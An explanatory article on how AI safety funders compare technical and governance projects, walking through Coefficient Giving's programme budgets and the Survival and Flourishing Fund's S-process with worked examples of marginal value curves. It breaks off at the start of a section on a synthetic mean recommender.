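# Funding mechanisms that elicit comparable valuations across AI safety projects

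## What makes valuations of technical and governance projects comparable

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Philanthropists fund much of the work, which falls into two broad kinds. Technical projects work on AI systems themselves, through interpretability (working out what a neural network computes from its internal activity), evaluations of what models can do, or alignment theory (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). Governance projects work on the laws, institutions and policies that control how people build and use AI.

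A donor with a limited budget has to trade technical and governance projects against each other, even if no one states the exchange rate. Some funding mechanisms require people to state it, in numbers or in money. In the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund runs, evaluators state the value of each additional dollar to each project, and a simulation turns these values into grant recommendations. In ratio comparisons, evaluators estimate how many times more valuable one project is than another. Retroactive funders pay for work once they can judge its results, and impact certificates let investors trade claims on those future payments. In regranting, a donor gives one person a budget to spread across projects at their own discretion.

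Two invented proposals show how these differ. In Project T, a team of interpretability researchers wants $600,000 to build a method that would show an auditor whether an AI model is hiding a dangerous ability. In Project G, a group of lawyers and policy analysts wants $400,000 to draft rules requiring AI companies to let outside auditors examine their strongest models before release. A funder with $1 million can pay for both, but one with $600,000 has to choose. T costs one and a half times as much as G, so it is the better buy only if the funder thinks it is worth more than one and a half times as much.

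### The default: a budget for each programme area

Large funders seldom face this choice so directly, because they divide their work into programme areas before they look at proposals. The most important example is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Together with Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, it accounts for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026.

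Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams have a theme. The Technical AI Safety team, as Coefficient Giving (2025) described it, funds technical research to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Governance work is handled separately and has been split between two leaders since July 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would lead US AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run that portfolio, kept a team now called "AI Governance & International Policy", which may still make some US grants during the handover. Another team, led by Claire Zabel, works across the themes on what to do if transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives within the next few years.

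Project T would therefore go to the technical team. Project G would go to Watney's people if its rules were meant for Washington and to Muehlhauser's if they were meant for Brussels. In each case, an investigator judges the proposal against the programme's own standard, and a typical grant then needs active sign-off from one other person. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving set no minimum or maximum number of grants and undertook to fund whatever seemed promising enough to clear "our general funding bar for this program". Technical researchers had a separate call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025). An officer can do this job well without comparing the value of T with that of G.

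The programmes also overlap more than the organisation chart suggests. The governance call invited work on "technical AI governance", such as model evaluations and technical safety standards. Project T, pitched as a tool for auditors, might have fitted that call as well as the technical one, and it would have faced a different bar there.

Separate technical and governance programmes can in principle reach the same allocation as a direct comparison, if the weakest grant in each does equal good per dollar. If the weakest technical grant does more good per dollar than the weakest governance grant, the funder should move money towards technical work until the two are equal. But checking whether they are equal requires a common scale, which separate funding bars do not provide.

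An outsider also cannot recover the scale from what each programme spends. Coefficient Giving's technical team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025. MATS, a research training programme, puts the 2025 total at $150 million or more in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page advertising placements with the team. The value of a dollar spent on technical work did not rise nearly fourfold in a year. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants there, attributed the earlier low figures to a shortage of grantmakers, partly because the team struggled to hire them, though he added that it had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for money. Coefficient Giving has since conceded that it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI was raising the returns to technical safety work. This implies that technical work should have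 had more money sooner, but the comparison was made after the fact and without a number.

There are still good reasons for the default. Specialists judge specialist work, and they can do it quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The organisation says staff time, not money, is the main limit on its work, and comparing programmes takes up that time.

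It once had a team for prioritising across its work on global catastrophic risks. When Ozzie, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, remarked that the team had disappeared around the middle of 2025, its last head replied that it had "never really achieved product-market fit". The head explained that the programme teams had wide remits, more expertise and better networks. In practice the prioritisation team had supported their projects and tried to improve methods of evaluating grants, and had not really done "cause prioritization" as most people would understand the phrase. This is decent evidence that a central comparison is hard to staff, but much weaker evidence that the comparison is not worth having, because by this account the team hardly attempted one.

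### Four grades of valuation

People can value projects more or less finely, and the grade of the valuation fixes what a funder can do with it.

The least detailed grade is yes or no. If a technical officer says yes to project T and a governance officer says yes to project G, a funder with $1 million can pay for both and needs no more information. But a funder with $600,000 can't pay for both, and the two answers don't help it choose between them.

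Rank order adds a little information. Suppose an evaluator puts T first, G second and a summer course for students third. Any three descending numbers express that ranking, whether 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1. Open Philanthropy (2025) published something similar for its technical call, a list of 21 research areas with stars against its favourite topics and daggers against those for which it would set a high bar. The marks showed applicants that a starred topic beat a daggered one, but not by how much, and the list covered only technical research. A ranking that puts T above G doesn't settle the choice between them, because T may still not be worth one and a half times as much.

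Differences between scores carry more information still. Suppose the evaluator scores T at 8, G at 5 and the summer course at 4, meaning that the step from G up to T is three times the step from the course up to G. If the scale's zero is arbitrary, the ratio of two scores is meaningless and can't show whether T clears the threshold of 1.5. Dividing 8 by 5 gives 1.6, which is above the threshold. Adding 10 to every score leaves the steps between projects unchanged, but the ratio becomes 18 to 15, or 1.2, which is below it. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Scores out of ten on a review form usually have this defect, because few reviewers have decided what a zero means.

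Ratios require a meaningful zero, and a natural one for grants is the outcome in which the project does not happen. An evaluator who measures both projects from that point can say that T is worth twice as much as G. Doubling or halving every number leaves this ratio unchanged, but shifting the zero changes it. In symbols, replacing each value *v* with any increasing function of *v* preserves rankings. Replacing *v* with *av* + *b*, where *a* is positive, also preserves the proportions between differences, but it preserves ratios only when *b* is zero. Of these, only a ratio of values can be compared with the ratio of prices. Here the value ratio of two exceeds the price ratio of one and a half, so this evaluator should buy T.

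Funders sometimes publish ratios. Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can typically recommend opportunities "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. This estimate has a true zero and a stated baseline, but it comes from an appeal to donors, with four reasons to support it and no calculation. The top of the range is also two and a half times the bottom. Both sides of the ratio combine technical and governance grants, so readers can't use it to compare the value of the two.

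### Two evaluators, two scales

Two evaluators' ratios may not combine even if each evaluator's ratios are meaningful. Suppose a machine-learning researcher gives T 10 points and G 5, and a former legislative aide gives T 20 points and G 40. Each has within-evaluator comparability, which means that one person's numbers for different projects share a scale, so their ratios are meaningful. But the researcher thinks T is worth twice as much as G, and the aide thinks the reverse.

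Averaging the points gives T 15 and G 22.5, so G wins. But the aide writes larger numbers than the researcher does, and nobody has established that her 40 stands for eight times the value of his 5. Dividing all her numbers by eight keeps her ratios the same but changes the averages to 6.25 for T and 5 for G, so T wins. Both calculations preserve the ratios each evaluator gave. Choosing between them requires between-evaluator comparability, where one person's 10 equals another person's 10, and neither evaluator can produce that alone, however careful they are.

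Dividing raters by programme area makes valuations harder to compare than they need to be. If one officer rates only technical projects and another rates only governance projects, each can be consistent, and comparisons within each programme will then be sound. But comparing a technical project with a governance project requires assuming that both officers use the same unit. Having at least some people rate both kinds would provide a common scale, though those people will usually know one kind much better than the other, so their ratings will be less expert.

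### The next dollar and the whole project

"How valuable is Project T?" can mean the value of everything T would do with $600,000, or the value of what it would do with one more dollar, given what it already has. The two come apart whenever the early money matters more than the late money, as it usually does. T's first $200,000 pays the lead researcher and an engineer; its last $200,000 pays for extra computing time. Suppose one evaluator gives these values, in arbitrary units, to successive blocks of money:

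| | Project T | Project G |
|---|---|---|
| First $200,000 | 50 | 35 |
| Second $200,000 | 30 | 25 |
| Third $200,000 | 10 | not requested |
| Whole project | 90 | 60 |

Taken whole, T is worth one and a half times as much as G and costs one and a half times as much, so an evaluator comparing totals should be indifferent between them per dollar. The values of the individual blocks show how to divide the money. With $600,000 to spend, the best purchases in order are T's first block (50), G's first (35) and T's second (30), for a total of 115. Funding all of T yields 90, and funding all of G and giving the remaining $200,000 to T yields 110.

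If *v*(*x*) is the value of the next dollar to a project that already has *x* dollars, the project's total value at a budget *B* is the integral of *v* from 0 to *B*. A funder can therefore calculate the total from the curve *v*, but can't recover the curve from the total. The curve may also rise in places. Half a set of audit rules may be worth nothing, in which case G's second $200,000 is worth more than its first, and buying the most valuable blocks first gives the wrong allocation.

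People in the field talk past each other over this distinction. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, drew a puzzled comment from a reader who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He named five organisations (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) that could absorb another $10 million in ways he thought net positive, so he did not see how a shortage of grantmakers could be holding money back. The post's author declined to discuss particular groups but gave general reasons why organisations that Coefficient Giving rates highly still have funding gaps. Some want a wider spread of donors, some only recently gained room for more money or are waiting in the queue, and some could spend more "in net-positive ways, but not above our ROI bar on the current margin". The commenter was asking whether the extra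 work would do any good, while the author was asking whether the next dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. An organisation's work can be excellent overall even if another dollar would add only mediocre value, often because a large donor has just paid for most of its plans.

The value of the next dollar to a governance project also depends on who gives it. Coefficient Giving argues that money is less fungible in policy work than in the direct delivery of services, because a group's sources of funding affect its standing. A right-of-centre group benefits from having recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European ones. Many grantees also want no single donor to supply most of their budget, so a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. If these conditions apply to Project G, its curve is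 different for each donor. Project T's researchers may care about independence too, but the source of their funding doesn't affect how well a method for reading neural networks works.

### Why Project T and Project G are hard to compare

So far the trouble has lain in the numbers. Some of it lies in the work.

T can show results sooner than G. Within a year or so, T can plant a hidden ability in a test model and see whether its method finds it. G can finish a draft in that time, but the draft protects nobody until a legislature adopts it, an agency enforces it and companies change what they do. The policy successes that funders admire became visible late. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and quotes a politician who was in the Senate when it passed as calling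 it "the most cost-effective national security expenditure in American history." Nobody could have made that judgement when the bill was still a draft. The programme is also one success picked from an unknown number of drafts that came to nothing, so it shows how valuable policy work can be but not how often it is that valuable.

The delay also makes valuations depend on when the evaluator expects transformative AI. An evaluator who expects it in three years will place almost no value on a rule that takes effect in five, while one who expects it in twenty may prefer the rule to any method fitted to today's models. The two could agree about the quality of both teams and still report ratios that favor different projects. To make ratios of T to G comparable, whoever asks for them therefore has to specify which date to assume.

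*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* points out that the ground truth for AI safety grants is whether the arrival of very powerful AI goes well, which nobody learns until it is too late to adjust the grants. Evaluators of both projects therefore rely on earlier signs, such as a detection rate for T or, for G, a clause that appears in a bill, and these signs have no common unit.

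Valuations also depend on how evaluators divide credit among the many people behind a result. Muehlhauser, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, attributes most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act and the export controls on chips. Suppose an audit law is worth 100 units and Project G was one of three groups that were each indispensable to it. Without G there would be no law, so G made a difference of 100, but the same is true of the other two groups, and the three contributions add up to 300. If the credit is split equally, G gets 33. If a fourth group would have replaced G, then G made no difference. Evaluators who agree on what happened can therefore value G's contribution at 100, 33 or 0,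 depending on their rule for sharing credit, and that rule matters more than anything they know about G. Technical work, some of which is on Muehlhauser's list, has the same problem. T's method will at least carry its creators' names, but a rival team might have found it a year later.

Policy work can also do harm. A badly drafted audit rule might write a weak test into law, reassure the public about unsafe models, and use up the political will for a better rule. Coefficient Giving asked applicants to its governance call to identify and prioritise significant ways in which their projects might fail or make things worse. The possibility of harm also complicates comparisons, because a ratio is unstable when a project's expected value is near zero and meaningless when it is negative. Suppose G has a 30 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 4 units of harm,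 and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is 3 minus 0.4, or 2.6. If the chance of harm rises to 40 per cent and its size to 10, the expected value is minus 1. An evaluator then can't sensibly say how many times better T is, and can't record the negative value on a form that accepts only positive numbers. If G's expected value is barely above zero, a small change in the estimated risk can move the ratio from 5 to 50. T can do harm as well, for instance if its discoveries help companies build more capable models faster. But a research team can often notice trouble and withhold a result, while a statute usually stays in force until a legislature amends it.

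The last difficulty is that each project's value depends on the other. An audit law needs tests that work, and a test does most good when somebody has to use it. One evaluator might value the possible outcomes like this:

| | G does not happen | G happens |
|---|---|---|
| T does not happen | 0 | 10 |
| T happens | 20 | 60 |

T alone is worth 20 and G alone is worth 10, a ratio of two to one. But if the funder is already funding T, G adds 40, and if it is already funding G, T adds 50. That ratio is 1.25, which is on the other side of the threshold set by the prices. The evaluator could correctly say that T is worth twice as much as G or a quarter more, so they need to know which other grants to assume.

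Real projects also depend on each other in this way. Under its former name, Coefficient Giving paid for the benchmark Cybench and supported another, LAB-Bench. Evaluators now use them to check frontier models for cybersecurity and biological risks before release. Such tests are worth more where a government institute or a law gives someone a reason to run them. If two officers in separate programmes each assumed that the other's project would not happen, they would value the pair in the example at 30 instead of 60, and might turn down both.

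### Four questions for every mechanism

Funders can still compare technical and governance projects, and they do so every time they set a budget. But a valuation is hard to interpret without knowing how someone arrived at it. Four questions can reveal this.

If one person compares a technical project with a governance project, that person's valuations of the two are comparable, and the remaining concern is whether they understand both. If different people value the projects, someone has to specify what links their scales.

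A scale for comparing technical and governance projects specifies whether valuations are yes-or-no judgments, rankings, differences or ratios, and whether they measure the value of the next dollar of funding or of the whole project. A procedure may also collect finer valuations than its evaluators can make, since an evaluator can enter 2.0 without having judged one project to be twice as valuable as another.

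Someone who gives a careless valuation may lose nothing, some standing among colleagues, part of a budget they wanted for something else, or their own money. Having something to lose encourages care, though not always about the right thing. Someone who profits by predicting what a later payer will like has reason to study the payer as well as the project.

Unlike a list of winners, a published ratio with reasons and a date lets readers dispute a particular step in the reasoning and revisit it once results are in.

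The programme-area default scores low on all four. No officer has to compare T with G. Each officer only decides yes or no, against one programme's bar. Officers don't state a number, so anything they risk depends on how the grant turns out. Outsiders can see who received money and how much, and can easily mistake the amount for a valuation. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress. Redwood's grant is about one and a half times as large per year. But the sums reflect each organisation's plans, since Redwood is scaling up its research and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and either grant might be better value for money.

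## How an evaluator states the value of each further dollar in the S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to charities, mainly for the donor Jaan Tallinn. In its S-process, each evaluator, called a recommender, values applications of every kind on one scale. A recommender who puts a number on Project T may therefore have to put one on Project G too, unlike an officer in a single programme.

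Tallinn developed the process with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for "simulation", because an app simulates where the money would go if funders deferred to different recommenders. Critch and Habryka were among the six recommenders when the fund, then new, ran a round in the last quarter of 2019. The fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) describes their tool as "a spreadsheet of marginal utility functions". "Marginal utility function" and "marginal value function" are other names for a project's next-dollar curve.

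### From applications to curves

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recalls in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he has taken part in four rounds. In his first, in 2021, recommenders began by declaring conflicts of interest and choosing organisations to investigate. Each then entered first estimates of how much good various amounts of money would do at each organisation. The software helped find the most important disagreements, which the group discussed over several meetings. Recommenders revised their estimates until the process locked them near the end of the last meeting.

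The fund later added a filter, so recommenders now normally consider an application only if it has at least $10,000 from "speculation granters", people with budgets for quick grants. Even so, about 200 proposals reached recommenders in 2026. Ethan, who runs the organisation behind the fund, gave that figure in a reply to *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critique by one of that year's recommenders. He said recommenders had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50.

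The fund asks recommenders for about 30 hours of work, which is nine minutes per proposal if there are 200. Mowshowitz has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. Recommenders can specify precise curves, but they base many of them on a quick reading.

### Three inputs for each application

In 2021 a recommender described each application with three inputs: the value of its first dollar, the amount at which further money is worth nothing, and the curvature between those points. If *F* is the value of the first dollar and *M* is the amount at which the value reaches zero, a straight line between them is

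*v*(*x*) = *F* × (1 − *x*/*M*),

where *x* is the money the project already has. One way to add curvature is to raise *x*/*M* to a power *k*. When *k* is 1, the line is straight. A larger *k* keeps the value high for longer before it drops, and a smaller *k* makes it drop early. These formulas are only illustrations, and the fund's app may draw its curves differently.

Suppose a recommender values T's first dollar at 10 and thinks T has no use for money beyond $600,000. The curvature makes a large difference in between:

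| Curvature | Next dollar after $300,000 | Next dollar after $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Early drop (*k* = ½) | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight line (*k* = 1) | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Late drop (*k* = 3) | 8.8 | 4.2 |

The curve gives value per dollar, so a recommender doesn't have to check separately whether T's value justifies its higher cost.

### One recommender with $400,000

Suppose Recommender A values the first dollar to T at 10 and the first dollar to G at 4. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $600,000 for T and $400,000 for G. The simulation spends A's money in steps of $1,000, each time on the project where A values the next dollar most.

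At first every step goes to T. T's value falls by one unit for each $60,000 it receives, so it reaches 4, the same as G's, once T has $360,000. After that, the two projects share the money. G's value falls by one unit for each $100,000, so the two values stay equal if G gets $100,000 for every $60,000 that T gets. A's last $40,000 therefore splits into $15,000 for T and $25,000 for G.

| A has spent | T has | G has | Next dollar to T | Next dollar to G |
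|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 10 | 4 |
| $360,000 | $360,000 | $0 | 4 | 4 |
| $400,000 | $375,000 | $25,000 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | 0 | 0 |

Algebra gives the same result. If *m* is the value at which the curves meet, T has 600,000 − 60,000*m* dollars and G has 400,000 − 100,000*m*. Setting the sum to $400,000 gives *m* = 3.75.

Multiplying all of A's numbers by ten doesn't change the grants. T's curve then starts at 100 and G's at 40, and the curves meet at 37.5, which still gives $375,000 to T and $25,000 to G. A can therefore choose any unit, which makes the task easier than it looks.

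A's own grants depend only on the order in which A would spend successive dollars, not even on the ratios between the numbers. Squaring the value at every point on both curves would raise the ratio between the first dollars from 2.5 to 6.25, but it would preserve that order and so leave the grants unchanged. Squaring only the first-dollar values, to 100 and 16, and keeping the lines straight would change the order. T's next dollar would still be worth 33 after $400,000, more than G's first dollar at 16, so G would get nothing. Because the order depends on the shape of the curves, a default shape can affect a grant as much as a judgement about the project does.

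The budget determines which inputs matter. With $1 million, A funds both projects in full, and the 10 and the 4 have no effect. Mowshowitz found the 2021 round close to this, with so much money for the available projects that an application mostly passed or failed. By 2024 he had far more good applications than he could fund, so the order of the top applications determined the grants.

### What it is worth to keep the money

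In 2021, recommenders also valued a virtual organisation named "hold". Money allocated to hold stayed with the funders for later rounds, so its curve showed how much recommenders valued a saved dollar.

Suppose A sets hold, the value of a saved dollar, at 5. T gets $300,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 5. G's first dollar is worth only 4, so G gets nothing and A returns the remaining $100,000. If A set hold below 3.75, A would spend the whole budget just as before. Hold also makes the other values easier to interpret. When hold is 5, a value of 10 for T's first dollar means that it does twice as much good as a saved dollar.

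To value holding money for later, a recommender has to guess how good later applications will be and how well someone else will choose among them. That value also depends on when the recommender expects transformative AI. In 2021 Mowshowitz was comfortable waiting for better opportunities. By 2024 he thought donors should spend much more aggressively, partly because the direction of AI regulation and many technical paths would soon be largely set. If G's chance depends on a bill before the legislature this year, a saved dollar can't buy the same chance next year. A recommender who values holding money by the general quality of future applications won't account for this unless they also raise G's curve.

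### Numbers that worked as rankings

Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates of impact in 2021 should have differed by orders of magnitude between organisations, but nobody entered values that far apart. Recommenders mostly ranked the organisations and then chose numbers to fit, which he attributed to wanting to seem reasonable or to hedge. He also found the numbers hard to interpret as anything more than a ranking.

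Suppose A thinks T's first dollar is worth a hundred times as much as G's, but enters 10 and 4 because 400 and 4 look extreme. With straight lines, entering 400 and 4 would give T $594,000 before G received anything. Entering 10 and 4 gives T only $360,000 before G starts to receive money. Compressing the ratio this way moves money from the project a recommender thinks is exceptional to the ones they think are ordinary.

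Recommenders have two reasons to compress their values somewhat. First, results vary more than anyone can predict, so a recommender who has read an application for nine minutes should pull an extreme guess back towards the average. Second, an excellent project may have only ordinary uses left for the next dollar. But applicants differ widely (one group in 2021 wanted to take children in Flint, Michigan, fly fishing), and neither reason explains why every value should fall within the same order of magnitude.

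Compression is probably worst for long shots. The examples of hard-to-back work in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024) are abstract mathematics that might change the world and policy efforts that look far too ambitious but might succeed. Mowshowitz also says he ranked every applicant that year and put most of them in the middle. So compression favours solid projects over risky ones in both technical and governance work, and need not favour technical work overall. It would hurt G if the case for G rested on a small chance of a very good law.

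### How the straight line rewarded large requests

The default curve in 2021 was a straight line, which made it profitable to ask for more. As Mowshowitz explained, if an organisation persuaded a recommender that it could use $1 million, the line still valued a further dollar at half the initial value after $500,000. If an organisation could use only $100,000, its line fell so fast that it was hard to give it even that much.

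T could exploit this by asking for $1.2 million. If A believes the request, keeps the value of the first dollar at 10 and moves the zero to $1.2 million, T's next dollar is still worth 6.7 after T has received $400,000. G then loses its $25,000 grant, even though T's plans for its first $400,000 haven't changed. G would gain much less by inflating its own request. If G asks for $800,000 and T doesn't change its request, G's grant rises only to about $31,000, because A values G's first dollar less than T's.

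Recommenders wanted a credible case for a large request, which technical teams may find easier to make than governance groups. A technical team can always propose to buy more computing time, while a small group drafting one set of rules has fewer uses for a second $400,000. A governance group that runs campaigns or opens offices abroad could expand more easily. Valuing each further dollar this way favors any project whose team can plausibly describe a larger version of it.

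A recommender could counteract this by bending the curve until the simulation gave an organisation the intended amount and little more. Mowshowitz considered that a hack, and rather dishonest if the inputs were supposed to be estimates. He preferred to be open about the incentives. His published advice to applicants included asking for a lot of money, telling a clear story about impact, associating with insiders and avoiding obvious risks of harm.

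Applicants seem to have listened, since in 2024 Mowshowitz saw many organisations request far more than they had ever spent. He reviewed the applications again to check whether each request was reasonable in context, tried to reward modest requests, and adjusted for organisations that wanted full rather than partial funding, several years' money at once, or unusually fast growth.

By then recommenders had also switched to describing the value of money with "a set of linear equations", which in effect lets them join straight segments with different slopes. Mowshowitz could give an organisation's first $100,000 a very high priority and put little or no value on anything more, however much it asked for. Suppose A values each dollar of T's first $200,000 at 10 and each later dollar at 3, while G's curve stays as it was. Out of $400,000, T gets $300,000 and G gets $100,000, and T gains nothing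 by doubling its request. Mowshowitz still guessed that asking for somewhat more helped on average, though less than before. It had backfired with at least one recommender.

Even with more flexible curves, recommenders may not draw what they believe. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes an experienced recommender in 2026 whose curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender raised some of the curves after the critic objected. Another recommender from that round, who thought he might be the one described, replied that the choice made more sense in context. A ceiling like that wouldn't affect T or G, but it would count against any large laboratory or policy institute. The critic also expected that several recommenders had kept the default settings for matching pledges, which are offers to match what other donors give. Recommenders learned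 the details only at the end of the process.

Some projects may not fit even the update planned in 2021, which would have accepted any curve that falls as a project receives more money. Audit rules may be worth nothing until they are finished, in which case G's $25,000 in the example could buy a few weeks of unusable drafting. A could draw G's curve as a flat line at its average value, so that G would receive nothing until the value of T's next dollar had fallen to the same level. That makes a useless partial grant less likely, but the budget could still run out before G is fully funded.

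### What goes into the number

Recommenders in 2021 were spending other people's money, and they had to decide how much to rely on their own values and how much on Tallinn's. They also had to consider what other donors would do. In 2024 Mowshowitz assigned a lower value to large grants to METR, which evaluates frontier models, although he thought its work was great, because METR could raise money elsewhere and he wanted to save his budget for organisations that would struggle to. He still valued a small grant to METR as an endorsement.

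Such adjustments are right for a funder deciding where to send the next dollar, but they mean that A may value G above T only because A expects a large donor to pay for T anyway. *SFF is very suboptimal* criticizes recommenders for taking too little account of how long applicants' existing money will last and of whether a grant merely replaces money from Good Ventures. Mowshowitz has no general solution for making one number reflect so many conflicting considerations, and he suspects that any improvement would make the process even more complicated.

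G's grant also depends on eligibility, which the curves don't measure. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the fund has recently tried eligibility policies that limit its support for "advocacy" projects, and recommenders found them confusing. If the fund counted drafting audit rules as advocacy, G could lose its grant no matter how highly A valued it.

Recommenders who draw careless curves can lose influence, though not their own money. Funders decide how much money to send through each recommender, and Mowshowitz expected one who went rogue to lose much of that money and not be invited back. This encourages recommenders to take care with the curves that are likely to change a grant. In 2021 they gave little thought to curves unlikely to change a grant once they had fixed obvious mistakes. Those curves mattered slightly more by 2024, because the fund had added a simulated recommender that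 averages everyone's curves.

### Projects that may do harm

In 2021 a recommender couldn't enter a negative value, so someone who thought a project was harmful gave it zero, the same as someone who thought it was useless. This doesn't affect the recommender's own grants, since neither project gets any of their money, but it matters when another recommender wants to fund the project they think is harmful. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the S-process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about.

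Suppose Recommender B thinks Project G's rules would backfire. B enters zero, but A's $25,000 still goes to G. A can't tell from the zero whether B thinks G is harmful or just not worth funding. To stop the grant, B has to explain the objection and persuade A.

In 2021, several organisations that someone had initially meant to fund received nothing after others argued that they were harmful. Recommenders could also issue an ultimatum, but the bar for that was very high. At first, any recommender could keep a grant off the public list without stopping the payment. The group unanimously gave up this power because not using it would have looked like endorsing the grant. In 2024, the fund marked a grant with an asterisk for each recommender who wanted to publicly disown it. The Charter Cities Institute's recommended grant of $119,000 had two asterisks.

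Recommenders probably respond to possible harm less consistently when they discuss it than they would if they put a number on it. Mowshowitz noticed that cheap projects with little promise could get through because they seemed unlikely to hurt anyone, while an obvious risk made recommenders very reluctant. Recommenders also tended to accept that conventional AI policy papers did something, because the story about their impact was familiar. A mild version of G that published a discussion paper might therefore pass more easily than one that drafted binding rules, even if the rules had a much higher expected value after subtracting the possible harm. T would have to show that its method wouldn't speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, which the 2021 recommenders all agreed was bad.

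Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative numbers, which the others would see clearly. The others could then decide how to respond, distinguishing between being convinced by an objection and merely deferring to it. He also suggested first funding the organisations that most recommenders would fund if they controlled all the money, so that nobody had to spend their own budget on an obvious choice while hoping that someone else would fund it instead.

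Negative numbers would at least let A tell a dull project from a dangerous one. They would also change averages, since 4 and 0 average to 2 but 4 and −4 average to 0. They wouldn't stop A's own grant to G unless the process let B's number count against A's money, and B would then have a reason to enter −1,000. Mowshowitz had looked for mathematical solutions and found that all of them created terrible strategic incentives. His account of the 2024 inputs describes new curve shapes but no negative values.

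### A spending order instead of a curve

In 2026 Habryka launched a successor platform based on the S-process, with its first recommendations due around 23 October. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) says evaluators there enter a "funding order", although Mowshowitz still describes the input as a curve. A's order would be to fund T until it has $360,000, then give $3 to T for every $5 to G until both are full. This produces the same grants as A's curves at any budget, but A doesn't have to claim that T's first dollar is worth two and a half times G's. It suits recommenders who were only ranking projects. But a donor who reads the order can't tell whether A thinks T's first dollar is slightly better than G's or a hundred times better.

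Evaluators on the new platform also cannot block each other's grants, and they no longer have to look at every application. Habryka encourages them to keep to subjects they understand, and Mowshowitz plans to leave out most applications outside his main interests. This should make each judgement better informed. But if a machine-learning researcher leaves out G and a policy expert leaves out T, neither has compared the two, so the funder has to compare them by deciding how much money to send through each evaluator.

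## How the S-process combines evaluators who use different scales

In the S-process, the funder decides how much money to send through each recommender by drawing a marginal value function for that recommender, with the same three inputs as a recommender's curve for a project. The funder has to do this because recommenders' curves describe how each person would spend a budget, but don't set its size or determine what happens when two recommenders want different things. A funder who thinks A has found one superb project and little else would start A's curve high and make it drop early.

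### The allocation, step by step

The simulation hands out about $1,000 at a time. Each step goes to the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most, and that recommender passes it to the project whose next dollar they value most. In outline:

```
directed[r] = 0 for every recommender r
received[p] = 0 for every project p

while the funder has at least $1,000 left:
    r = recommender with the highest trust(r, directed[r])
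    p = project with the highest value(r, p, received[p])
    give $1,000 to p
    add $1,000 to directed[r] and to received[p]
```

Here *trust* is the funder's curve for a recommender, and *value* is that recommender's curve for a project. If there are several funders, they take turns.

The amount a project has received includes money from all recommenders, so once recommender B has funded part of project G, recommender A also values G's next dollar less. Recommenders can also fund their second choices because someone else has already funded their first, so a list of who funded what does not reliably show how much each recommender valued each project.

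In 2025 the fund's app also raised the evaluations of applicants who took some of their money as a matching pledge, to reflect the outside donations they would have to attract, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The funder could adjust the final amounts by hand.

### Two recommenders who disagree

From here on, Recommender B is enthusiastic about G and writes larger numbers than A does. All four curves are straight lines that reach zero at $600,000 for T and $400,000 for G.

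| | First dollar to T | First dollar to G |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10 | 4 |
| Recommender B | 20 | 80 |

Suppose the funder has $400,000 and draws the same curve for both recommenders. The recommenders then take turns and direct $200,000 each. A gives everything to T because, even when the money runs out, A values the next dollar to T at 6.7, compared with 2 for G. B gives everything to G because B still values the next dollar to G at 40, compared with 13.3 for T. Each project therefore gets $200,000.

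B could multiply every number by a thousand and the grants would stay the same. The loop only compares the funder's values across recommenders and each recommender's values across projects. It never compares A's 10 with B's 80, so different evaluators' values don't need to be comparable with each other.

The grants are equal because the funder trusted A and B equally, so the amounts don't show that T and G are equally good. Neither recommender thinks they are. A thinks T's first dollar is worth two and a half times as much as G's, and B thinks it is worth a quarter as much.

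### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

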